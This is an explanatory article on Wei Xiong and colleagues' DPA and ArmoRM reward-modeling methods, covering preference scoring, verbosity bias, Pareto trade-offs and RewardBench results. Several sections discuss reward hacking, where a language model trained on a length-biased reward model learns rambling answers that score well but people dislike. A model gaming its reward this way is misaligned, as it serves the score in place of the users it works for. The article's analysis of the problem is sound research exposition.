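# Wei Xiong's work on multi-objective and interpretable reward models: DPA and ArmoRM

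## Why a single reward score is a problem

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) and ArmoRM, two methods from 2024, judge a language model's answers on several named qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. The usual practice at the time was to give each answer a single score. DPA lets a user steer a language model by writing numerical weights into the prompt. ArmoRM is a reward model, which scores responses to prompts in place of a human judge when developers train a language model. It predicts 19 named ratings and then combines them.

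Haoxiang Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is first author of both papers. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents DPA. It appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and Wang, Yong Lin and Wei Xiong contributed equally to it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM. It appeared as a preprint on 18 June 2024 and in the Findings of EMNLP, another large conference in the field, that November. Wang and Xiong contributed equally to it.

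Xiong described himself on his homepage that summer as a first-year doctoral student at Illinois, working with Tong Zhang (a co-author of both papers) and Nan Jiang. He also started RLHFlow, a project that publishes step-by-step recipes for training language models on human preferences using only open datasets. The team released ArmoRM through RLHFlow and built it on a reward model that Hanze Dong, Xiong, Wang and others had already trained.

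### From human choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a language model to produce responses that a reward model or human comparisons favour. It normally begins with a model that already imitates good example answers. People then pick the better of two responses to a prompt. To build the reward model, developers take a copy of a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it on these choices until the chosen responses tend to score above the rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The best-known algorithm for this is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains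 the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt *x* and responses *y₁* and *y₂* with scores *r*:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

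If the first response scores 1 point more than the second, the probability that it is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 7.2 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

### Two complaints about one number

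In the DPA paper, Wang and colleagues object that a single score averages over people who disagree. In their example, two users prefer the longer of two answers and a third prefers the concise one. (The paper's wording and preference symbols contradict each other here, but its explanation only makes sense on this reading.) A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those three votes would score the longer answer higher by ln 2, about 0.69, which gives it a two-in-three chance of being preferred. That accurately reflects the group's votes, but RLHF then maximises the score by producing the longer answer every time, for all three users.

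The paper calls this the Condorcet paradox, which is not quite right. Condorcet's paradox is a cycle, in which a majority favours A over B, a majority favours B over C, and a majority favours C over A. No single score can represent a cycle, because a score ranks the answers in one order. The third user in the example has simply been outvoted. Letting all users set their own weights on helpfulness and verbosity solves that problem, because nobody's preferences are averaged with anybody else's. It does not help a person whose own preferences form a cycle, since a weighted score still ranks the answers in one fixed order for each user.

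The ArmoRM paper raises a different objection, which is that nobody can see why a response scored well. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. An ordinary reward model returns only the total, so developers would probably discover the problem late, when the language model they had trained on those scores began producing rambling responses. This is a case of reward hacking, where training produces responses that score high but that people do not like. If the reward model also returned the parts, developers could see the 60% and reset the weights so that only helpfulness counted. The example assumes that length does not affect the helpfulness part itself.

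### Verbosity bias

Length was a natural example to choose because, by 2024, there was good evidence that verbosity bias drove much of what RLHF did. Verbosity bias is the tendency of a judge or reward model to score longer responses higher when their quality is no better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward rose by 0.82. Only 0.02 of that rise, about 2%, remained when they compared responses of similar length. The share that remained was higher on the other two datasets, at 27% for dialogue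 and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

Singhal and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and rewarding length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting answers to the pre-RLHF model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated annotators may be biased toward longer answers. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the pre-RLHF model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time, so length-only training must have changed something besides length.

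The reward models seemed to be the main source of the bias toward longer responses. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt was 0.72. Human labellers had picked the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, so the scores favoured length much more strongly than the labellers did.

Length bias persists, though not always in the same direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both averaged between 170 and 185 words) and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small pre-2022 language model, did this no more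 often than chance when the answers were of similar length, but at a high rate when the correct answer was padded. With several of the newer models, padding a correct answer made it more likely to score below a shorter wrong one. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the advantage of long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. ArmoRM, which has its own length correction, was not among the five models tested.

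### Ratings in place of choices

Scoring several qualities separately requires data that rates them separately. Both projects therefore rely on absolute ratings, where a rater scores a single response on a fixed scale. Developers often convert such ratings into pairwise choices before training, and the ArmoRM paper points out that this discards how far apart the ratings were. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, "the second is better". Wang and colleagues do not test how much this loss matters, but they argue that nobody has justified it.

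One of the two main sources of ratings is HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Zhilin Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had a 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Some 200 raters in the United States then scored each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained. Rating responses singly takes less work than comparing every pair, since ten responses to a prompt need ten ratings but 45 comparisons.

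In HelpSteer, verbosity is a human rating of how much detail a response contains, and the guidelines describe the low end as direct and free of extra wording. The rating is related to length but is not a word count. Its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.26, compared with 0.85 for correctness, so these raters, at least, did not treat detail and helpfulness as nearly the same thing.

The other source, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), is much larger and involves no human raters. A pool of 17 language models produced its 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason, and gave an overall score in a separate pass. For the four qualities, it rated all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep the ratings consistent. Although each response received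 an absolute score, comparison with the other responses may have influenced it.

Cui and colleagues also have some evidence that rating qualities separately helps. A reward model trained on the average of the four ratings matched human choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets, compared with 69.9% for one trained on the overall score. The gap was wider on WebGPT, at 65.2% to 62.0%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, which alone might have made them noisier.

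The HelpSteer team, for its part, found GPT-4 ratings "difficult to trust" without human checks. DPA and ArmoRM use both datasets.

### Turning several ratings back into one score

Training still needs a single number to maximise, so the ratings have to be combined. The simplest way is linear scalarization, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Suppose four possible answers have the following ratings out of 100, and the user wants high helpfulness and low verbosity.

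| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 80 | 47.5 |
| C | 75 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets answer A, while one who puts a weight of −0.5 on verbosity gets answer C. Nobody should want D, because C is more helpful and less verbose. The other three answers form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can be improved without making another worse.

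Answer B is on the front and might suit someone who finds A too long and C too thin, but no weights will select it. It beats A only if the penalty on verbosity is above 0.67 per point, and it beats C only if the penalty is below 0.2. Linear scalarization can miss compromises of this kind, where the front bends inwards. In the DPA paper, Wang and colleagues claim only that trying all the different weights covers "a significant area" of the front.

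### How RewardBench scores a reward model

ArmoRM's main results come from RewardBench, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes its prompts, which each come with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and a higher score for the chosen one counts as a win. Random scoring would win 50% of the time.

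| Category | Pairs | Weight | What the pairs test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 1 | Telling good everyday answers from poor ones |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 1 | Trick questions and answers that only look right |
| Safety | 740 | 1 | Refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1 | Correct code and mathematics against faulty versions |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 0.5 | Test sets from older preference datasets |

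The overall score is the average of the five accuracies, with Prior Sets given half weight because Lambert and colleagues consider them noisy and their tasks poorly defined. For example, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B scored 99.4, 65.1, 87.8, 86.4 and 74.9 in the order of the table, which gives (99.4 + 65.1 + 87.8 + 86.4 + 37.45) / 4.5 = 83.6. The overall score doesn't show that this model was almost perfect on Chat but wrong on about a third of Chat Hard.

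The RewardBench benchmark checks whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, regardless of the gap between their scores. It also doesn't test whether a rating labelled "honesty" tracks honesty. Nor does a high score guarantee that training with the reward model will produce a good language model. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), which announced the benchmark, lists the link between the two as future work.

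## DPA: steering a language model with numerical weights

The weights in a DPA prompt are those of a linear scalarization. A single language model adjusts its answers to them without retraining or using a reward model at inference time. The model learns which weights go with which kinds of answer during training, which depends on a reward model with ten outputs.

### The reward model

Wang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They added a linear layer that maps the model's final internal state to ten numbers. Five of these predict HelpSteer's ratings and five predict UltraFeedback's, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The team also kept the ordinary next-word prediction loss because it made the predicted ratings more accurate.

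The experiments reduce the ten outputs to two. Helpfulness is the average of UltraFeedback's four separate ratings, excluding the overall score, and verbosity comes from HelpSteer. All of DPA's fine-tuning prompts come from UltraFeedback, which has no verbosity ratings, so the verbosity scores that steer DPA are extrapolated from HelpSteer's 37,000 responses to a different set of prompts. Haoxiang Wang's model card for the reward model compares its predictions with human ratings for one response, a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The raters gave the list 2 out of 4 for verbosity, and the model's prediction converts to 1.3 on that scale.

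### How the weights choose a response

The user's preference vector *v* holds one weight for each objective. If *r₁* is helpfulness and *r₂* is verbosity, the score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R(x,v,y)=v\cdot r(x,y)=v_1 r_1(x,y)+v_2 r_2(x,y),\qquad v_1^2+v_2^2=1$$

Here are two invented responses, scored first for a user who cares only about helpfulness and then for one who also wants brevity.

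| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score with v = (1, 0) | Score with v = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 70 | 60 | 70 | 56 − 36 = 20 |
| Shorter | 62 | 40 | 62 | 49.6 − 24 = 25.6 |

The choice flips to the shorter response, which is 8 points less helpful but 20 points less verbose. It scores higher whenever a point of verbosity lowers the score by more than 0.4 times what a point of helpfulness adds. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both would double every score without changing the order. This is why DPA can require the squares of the weights to add up to one without excluding any preference. With two objectives, a single angle is therefore enough to describe a preference, such as 0° for helpfulness alone and about −37° for (0.8, −0.6).

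### The training loop

DPA uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a method that Meta had used for Llama 2. Wang and colleagues preferred it to PPO, which they consider unstable and demanding on GPU memory. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a preference vector at random, and have the current language model write several responses.
2. Rate each response with the reward model, compute *R*, and keep only the highest-scoring response.
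3. Fine-tune the language model to reproduce the kept responses, with the preference vector written in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message).

The language model was trained on many examples in which a certain pair of numbers came before a certain kind of answer. When somebody uses it, it imitates those examples and doesn't calculate *R*. The "arithmetic control" in the paper's title refers to the numbers the user writes.

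During training, Wang and colleagues sampled the angle uniformly between −45° and 0°, so the weight on verbosity was never positive. They saw no need for positive weights because helpfulness and verbosity ratings tend to rise together, and a model trained for helpfulness alone already writes longer answers. At −45°, a point of verbosity lowers the combined reward as much as a point of helpfulness raises it.

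The published model has the same limits. Its system prompt takes the weights multiplied by 100 and rounded, and the recommended helpfulness weight in Wang's model card is 71 to 100. For −15°, the instruction is to maximise "helpfulness\*97 + verbosity\*-26". The model was not trained on weights for users who want more detail than the helpfulness-only setting provides, or who care more about brevity than helpfulness.

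The paper illustrates the effect with a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet*. A model trained with DPO wrote 869 characters, and the DPA model with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 wrote 140. This single example does not show how reliably the steering works. The model card's sample summary of the same play, written at the milder −15° setting, is five paragraphs long.

### The experiment

The main rival was Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and among the best models of its size when it came out. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues started DPA from Zephyr's supervised checkpoint, the version that had learned from example answers but had not yet gone through DPO. (The model card for the published DPA model names a different starting point, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so it may not be the exact model in the paper.)

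Zephyr's supervised checkpoint had not been trained to follow numerical weights, so the team generated the first batch of responses with SteerLM, an earlier method in which the user asks for particular ratings. They trained a SteerLM model on half of UltraFeedback's prompts and used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, aiming for a range of helpfulness and verbosity ratings. In later iterations, the latest DPA model generated 16 responses per prompt for each of five preference vectors, and the team kept the best response for each vector.

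Training ran for four iterations of about 60 GPU hours each. Every iteration restarted from the supervised checkpoint and switched to the other half of the prompts, so the model never wrote training responses to prompts it had just trained on. The team also mixed in original UltraFeedback responses, about 15% of the data, to reduce the loss of existing skills.

### Two results that differ

The first test used 2,000 validation prompts from UltraFeedback and ten preference vectors, with two responses for each combination. (The paper prints the last vector with a positive verbosity weight, presumably because a minus sign is missing.) The reward model scored the responses, and the team plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. From the first iteration onwards, DPA scored higher on helpfulness than the supervised model, Zephyr-β and SteerLM at the same verbosity, across the trade-off.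 Each further iteration improved DPA's curve.

However, the reward model that scored this test had also selected DPA's training responses. Zephyr-β learned from preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings and never trained against this reward model. The test shows that DPA scores well on its own reward model at every setting, a real achievement for one language model, but it can't show that people would find the answers more helpful.

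In the second test, AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The models won roughly 5% to 12% of these comparisons. DPA did better than SteerLM but no longer had the clear lead over Zephyr-β that it had in the first test, and Wang and colleagues describe it only as "competitive" with that model.

They attribute this to the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo having different preferences, so fitting one closely doesn't guarantee success with the other. That is plausible, and a little worrying, because the helpfulness ratings used to train the reward model came from GPT-4. DPA's shorter answers may also have lost some comparisons because of the judge's bias toward longer ones. The paper mentions that AlpacaEval's creators had noticed this bias in their judges.

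AlpacaEval also doesn't measure whether the answers followed the weights, because it applies one standard to all of them. *One Model for All*, a 2026 paper on training a single steerable model, distinguishes "controllability", meaning behaviour that changes systematically with the user's preferences, from "alignment", meaning optimisation towards one fixed preference. The evidence for DPA's controllability comes almost entirely from its own reward model. Wang and colleagues report no human evaluation and tested only two objectives, although the method allows any number. They do warn that DPA could amplify any biases in the reward model.

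### The claimed advantages over SteerLM and rewarded soups

A SteerLM user asks for specific ratings, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Wang and colleagues object that some combinations are impossible. For example, there may be no very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words, and a model asked for one may respond unpredictably. DPA avoids this problem because its weights are used to compare possible responses, one of which always has the highest weighted score, rather than to set a target.

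The argument is sound, but it shows only that the request makes sense. The model may still fail to produce the best response. Weights are also vaguer than ratings, because the user can't ask for a particular level of detail. The same angle of −30° might produce two sentences for one prompt and two paragraphs for another.

The paper doesn't measure how often SteerLM's users would make impossible requests, but its own comparison may have included many. For each of five verbosity levels, the team found the highest helpfulness rating that occurred with it in UltraFeedback, then asked SteerLM for that pair of ratings on every prompt. A pair that is possible for one prompt may be impossible for another, so SteerLM might have done better with more modest requests.

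With rewarded soups, developers train one language model per objective and then average the models' parameters using the user's weights. Ten objectives require ten stored models, and every new set of weights requires a new average. DPA needs only one model for any number of objectives or users. This advantage is small with two objectives, and DPA's experiments did not include rewarded soups.

Later work suggests that averaged specialist models would have been a weak baseline. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaging two specialist models gave worse trade-offs everywhere than training a separate model with PPO for each set of weights, partly because the specialist trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

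### Can weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front?

DPA trains only on responses that rank first under some weighted sum. Wang and colleagues claim that such sums cover a significant area of the Pareto front. But the paper they cite just before this claim, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), concludes that weighted sums cannot in general trace the whole front and tend to miss the balanced solutions. Han Zhao co-authored both papers.

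Hu and colleagues proved this for small linear networks in which several prediction tasks share a layer too narrow for all of them. The results such a network can achieve form several curved surfaces, with creases where the surfaces meet. Minimizing a weighted sum is like pressing a flat board against this shape and finding the points it touches. The weights set the board's tilt. At any tilt, the board rests on the bulges on either side of a crease, so no choice of weights reaches the bottom of the crease, even if that point is on the Pareto front.

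They also tried 100,000 random weightings on three tasks from a robotics dataset. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where performance was good on one or two tasks, and left much of the middle empty. Two algorithms that don't use fixed weights found balanced solutions in that gap.

It is unclear how much of this applies to DPA. Hu and colleagues also give a condition under which weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off: it must be possible to flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so in their setting weighted sums can fall short only when there are three or more tasks. DPA's experiments had two objectives. If the tasks are drawn at random, the chance of meeting the condition falls rapidly as their number grows. But a large language model is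 not a small linear network, so the guarantee for two tasks and the failures with three may not carry over.

Randomness can avoid this problem, at least for averages. Hu and colleagues point out that if a system picks one of two models at random for each input, its average results fall on a straight line between theirs, which fills in the creases. Language models already choose their responses partly at random. Of the four answers rated in the section on single scores, no weights would select answer B, with helpfulness 80 and verbosity 65. A model that gave answer A half the time and answer C the other half would average 82.5 and 60, which is better than B on both. But each user would get either the long answer or the thin one, not a compromise. DPA's validation curve averages over 2,000 prompts, so it could look smooth even if the answers to many individual prompts jumped from one extreme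 to the other.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that when every weight is positive, the solution with the highest weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front. A negative weight on verbosity counts as a positive weight on brevity. The guarantee weakens when a weight is zero. At DPA's helpfulness-only setting, two equally helpful responses tie even if one is twice as long.

The experiments by Li and colleagues seem to fit the theory. Their method computes, for each objective, the change to the model's parameters that would improve it fastest, and scales these changes to equal size before applying the user's weights. It mostly beat a plain weighted sum of rewards when the weights were balanced, at 0.4 and 0.6, and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. But this method also adds up the objectives with fixed weights, so its advantage could come from keeping one objective from dominating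 the other during training, rather than from reaching points that a weighted sum can't.

### Later steerable methods

The closest successor to DPA is MO-ODPO, which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Like DPA, it writes the weights into the prompt. For each prompt and set of weights, the model writes two responses, reward models score them, and a DPO step makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. DPA instead learns only from the highest-scoring responses.

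Gupta and colleagues tested how well MO-ODPO trades off helpfulness against harmlessness, and summary quality against factual consistency. When scored by the reward models used in training, it gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-steered version of reinforcement learning. Unlike DPA's team, they also checked the steering with an outside judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It compared 1,000 responses written under weights that strongly favoured one objective or the other, and MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than the other methods'.

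DPA was not among those rivals, but Gupta and colleagues write that methods built on supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling, including DPA, had so far been less steerable and performed worse. Their own evidence for this comes from Rewards-in-Context, which shares DPA's training recipe but uses prompts that specify target ratings, as SteerLM does. It reached a good spread of trade-offs early and then stopped improving.

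They also found that steering can fail if training draws the weights from the wrong distribution. When most training weights were extreme, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, the problem was too many middling weights, which made the model produce much the same trade-off whatever the user asked for. DPA drew its angles evenly, and its paper reports no tests of other distributions.

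Training does seem necessary. *MATO* (2026) compares methods as the weights on helpfulness and humour move from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.2. Rewards-in-Context and two other trained methods produced smooth, evenly spread trade-offs. Writing the weights into the prompt of a model without such training produced good answers, but they were badly spread across the trade-off.

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, again studied helpfulness and verbosity, scoring responses with DPA's reward model. His method learns a separate parameter update for each objective and adds the updates in proportions the user chooses. He criticises DPA for not being modular in this way, which is fair because adding an objective to DPA means retraining the model. But he compared his method only with versions of DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter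 model and 100 prompts, so the results don't show whether it steers better than DPA.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) independently tested the published DPA model in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*. They requested weights at angles between 10° and 45°. Under their definition of the angle, these settings reward verbosity, which DPA's training never did. They generated five responses with the requested weights and five with different weights within 30° of them, then used DPA's reward model to pick the response from each group that best fitted the requested weights. GPT-4o-mini judged the two picks.

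On UltraFeedback prompts, the response picked from the neighbouring weights won 55.1% of the time at 10° and 69.1% at 45°. The trend was similar on two other datasets, and human raters also preferred these responses. Mao and colleagues conclude that DPA's steering gets worse as requests move away from its training range. That is likely, but the win rate rose even more steeply on one dataset, from 52.1% to 94.3%, for an ordinary Mistral model with no training on weights. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety among the five responses to choose from.

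## ArmoRM: a reward model with 19 named ratings

ArmoRM uses the same kind of ratings as DPA, but a small network sets the weights instead of the user. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for a response, the network weights them based on the prompt, and the score is the weighted sum. Two people who send the same prompt get the same weights, so ArmoRM can't adjust to users' different preferences. It is meant to let developers see where a score came from.

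Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid for combining the ratings. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but much less when somebody wants help with a maths problem.

### Predicting the ratings

Training has two stages. The first starts from the Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong, Xiong, Wang and others had built on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, the last layer of this model produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *f(x, y)*, from which it originally computed a single score. As in DPA's reward model, a linear layer now predicts the ratings instead. It has a separate list of 4,096 coefficients, *wᵢ*, for each objective. The predicted rating is *rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)*. If *aᵢ* is the actual rating, training minimises

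$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{i\ \text{with a rating}}\big(w_i\cdot f(x,y)-a_i\big)^2$$

The actual ratings come from eight datasets, and the team converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
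| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction-following (shared with UltraFeedback) |

Helpfulness appears twice. Wang and colleagues kept the two versions apart because human raters produced one and GPT-4 the other, using different guidelines.

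Each example has ratings only from its own dataset, so it has at most five of the 19. The formula skips the missing ratings, which make up about 83% of all possible ratings. This is a sensible way to merge datasets, but it leaves some outputs unconstrained. For example, nothing in training determines what code readability rating a poem should get.

The original 8 billion parameters stay frozen, so the team could run each response through the model once, save the 4,096 numbers and fit the coefficients by linear regression on a CPU. The drawback is that the frozen model was trained to produce one overall score, so the new layer can separate honesty from helpfulness only as far as the old model's last layer already does. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the 19 predictions are on new responses.

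### Choosing the weights

The second stage trains the gating network, which has three hidden layers and about 6 million parameters. Its input is *f(x)*, the 4,096 numbers that the frozen model produces at the end of the prompt. These numbers cannot depend on the response, because the model processes text from left to right. They also require no extra computation, because the model must process the prompt anyway to score the response.

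The network's last step is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. If *gᵢ* is the weight of objective *i*, the final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y),\qquad g_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i g_i=1$$

Here *rᵢ′* is the predicted rating after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues call the design a mixture of experts, meaning a system in which a network sets the weight of each of several predictors.

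No dataset contains the right weights for a prompt, so the gating network learns them from choices. The team used ten datasets with about a million pairs of chosen and rejected responses, covering general chat, safety, code and mathematics. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}}-R_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The extra number β is needed because the scores lie close together. If two scores differ by 0.02, the Bradley-Terry rule without β would give the better response only a 50.5% chance of being preferred. With β at its starting value of 100, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts β along with the network, but β doesn't affect which response scores higher.

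This stage took less than ten minutes on a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU, again because the team had saved the frozen model's outputs. Several of the ten datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, contain pairs made from ratings. Wang and colleagues had criticised this conversion for discarding information, but ArmoRM has already learned from the full ratings.

### The verbosity correction

Most of the ratings are highly correlated with verbosity. Since the gating network cannot give any of them a negative weight, the weighted sum would also tend to favour verbose responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the predicted verbosity from each rating:

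$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose each λ so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback, the corrected rating has zero correlation with predicted verbosity. They use Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers. The calculation is easier to follow with ordinary correlation, which is zero when the covariance is zero:

$$\text{Cov}(r_i-\lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}},\,r_{\text{verbose}})=\text{Cov}(r_i,r_{\text{verbose}})-\lambda_i\,\text{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})=0$$

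$$\lambda_i=\frac{\text{Cov}(r_i,r_{\text{verbose}})}{\text{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}=\text{corr}(r_i,r_{\text{verbose}})\times\frac{\text{sd}(r_i)}{\text{sd}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

Suppose helpfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity, and their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.10. Then λ is 0.5 × 0.12 / 0.10 = 0.6. A response with helpfulness 0.80 and verbosity 0.70 gets a corrected rating of 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.38. A less verbose response with helpfulness 0.74 and verbosity 0.50 gets 0.74 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.44, so it now ranks higher. Spearman correlation has no such formula for λ, because changing λ can reorder the responses, so one has to find λ by trying different values.

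The correction also explains how verbosity can count against a response when no gate is negative. Collecting all the verbosity terms in the final score gives a total weight of

$$g_{\text{verbose}}-\sum_i g_i\lambda_i$$

For example, if the gates are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity, and the corresponding λ values are 0.6, 0.4 and 1, the total weight on verbosity is 0.2 − (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.20) = −0.42.

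Setting λ to 1 for verbosity itself is an assumption, but any other value would leave a multiple of the verbosity rating, which is perfectly correlated with it. With λ at 1 for verbosity and positive for the other ratings, verbosity has a negative weight for every prompt, even when the user asks for as much detail as possible.

### What zero correlation leaves in place

A corrected rating can have zero correlation with length across a whole dataset and still be strongly biased towards long answers on particular prompts. Suppose the rating rises from 0.40 for short answers to 0.50 for long ones on coding prompts, but falls from 0.50 to 0.40 on factual questions. With equal numbers of both, the correlation is zero, even though long answers get higher ratings on every coding prompt.

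The gating network can then bring the bias back into the average. If this rating has a weight of 0.6 on coding prompts and 0.1 on factual ones, long answers gain 0.06 on coding prompts and lose only 0.01 on factual ones. Training pushes the network toward such weights if the people or models who chose between the training responses preferred longer ones.

The correction also relies on predicted verbosity, which for UltraFeedback is again extrapolated from HelpSteer. It does not separate padding from useful detail, so if detailed answers have higher ratings partly because they are better, the subtraction removes some of that deserved advantage too.

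Training a language model against the score creates another problem. The λs fit the responses that UltraFeedback's 17 models wrote, but RLHF searches for the responses that score highest, which may be longer than any in UltraFeedback or combine length with another feature that ArmoRM overrates. Reward-model changes that don't target length can also greatly affect it. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a penalty on unusually extreme scores during reward-model training, after which RLHF produced responses 40% shorter.

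Wang and colleagues don't test the correction. They report no results for ArmoRM without it, no measurement of how the score varies with length, and no language model trained on the scores. The correction probably reduces verbosity bias on data like UltraFeedback, but they don't estimate by how much.

### Results on RewardBench

The paper's evidence for ArmoRM is its accuracy on RewardBench, where it scored 89.0 in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. It ranked first among the open models that Lambert and colleagues list, and almost matched NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 reward model, which has more than 40 times as many parameters.

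| Category | Nemotron-4 340B | ArmoRM with gating | ArmoRM with fixed weights | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 89.3 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 87.1 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Prior Sets | 67.4 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

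Wang and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 as a cheaper annotator for many jobs. They acknowledge testing on only one benchmark, only in English, and only with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The near-tie with Nemotron-4 depends partly on Prior Sets, the category that RewardBench's creators trust least. Without it, the averages are 92.0 for Nemotron-4 and 90.8 for ArmoRM.

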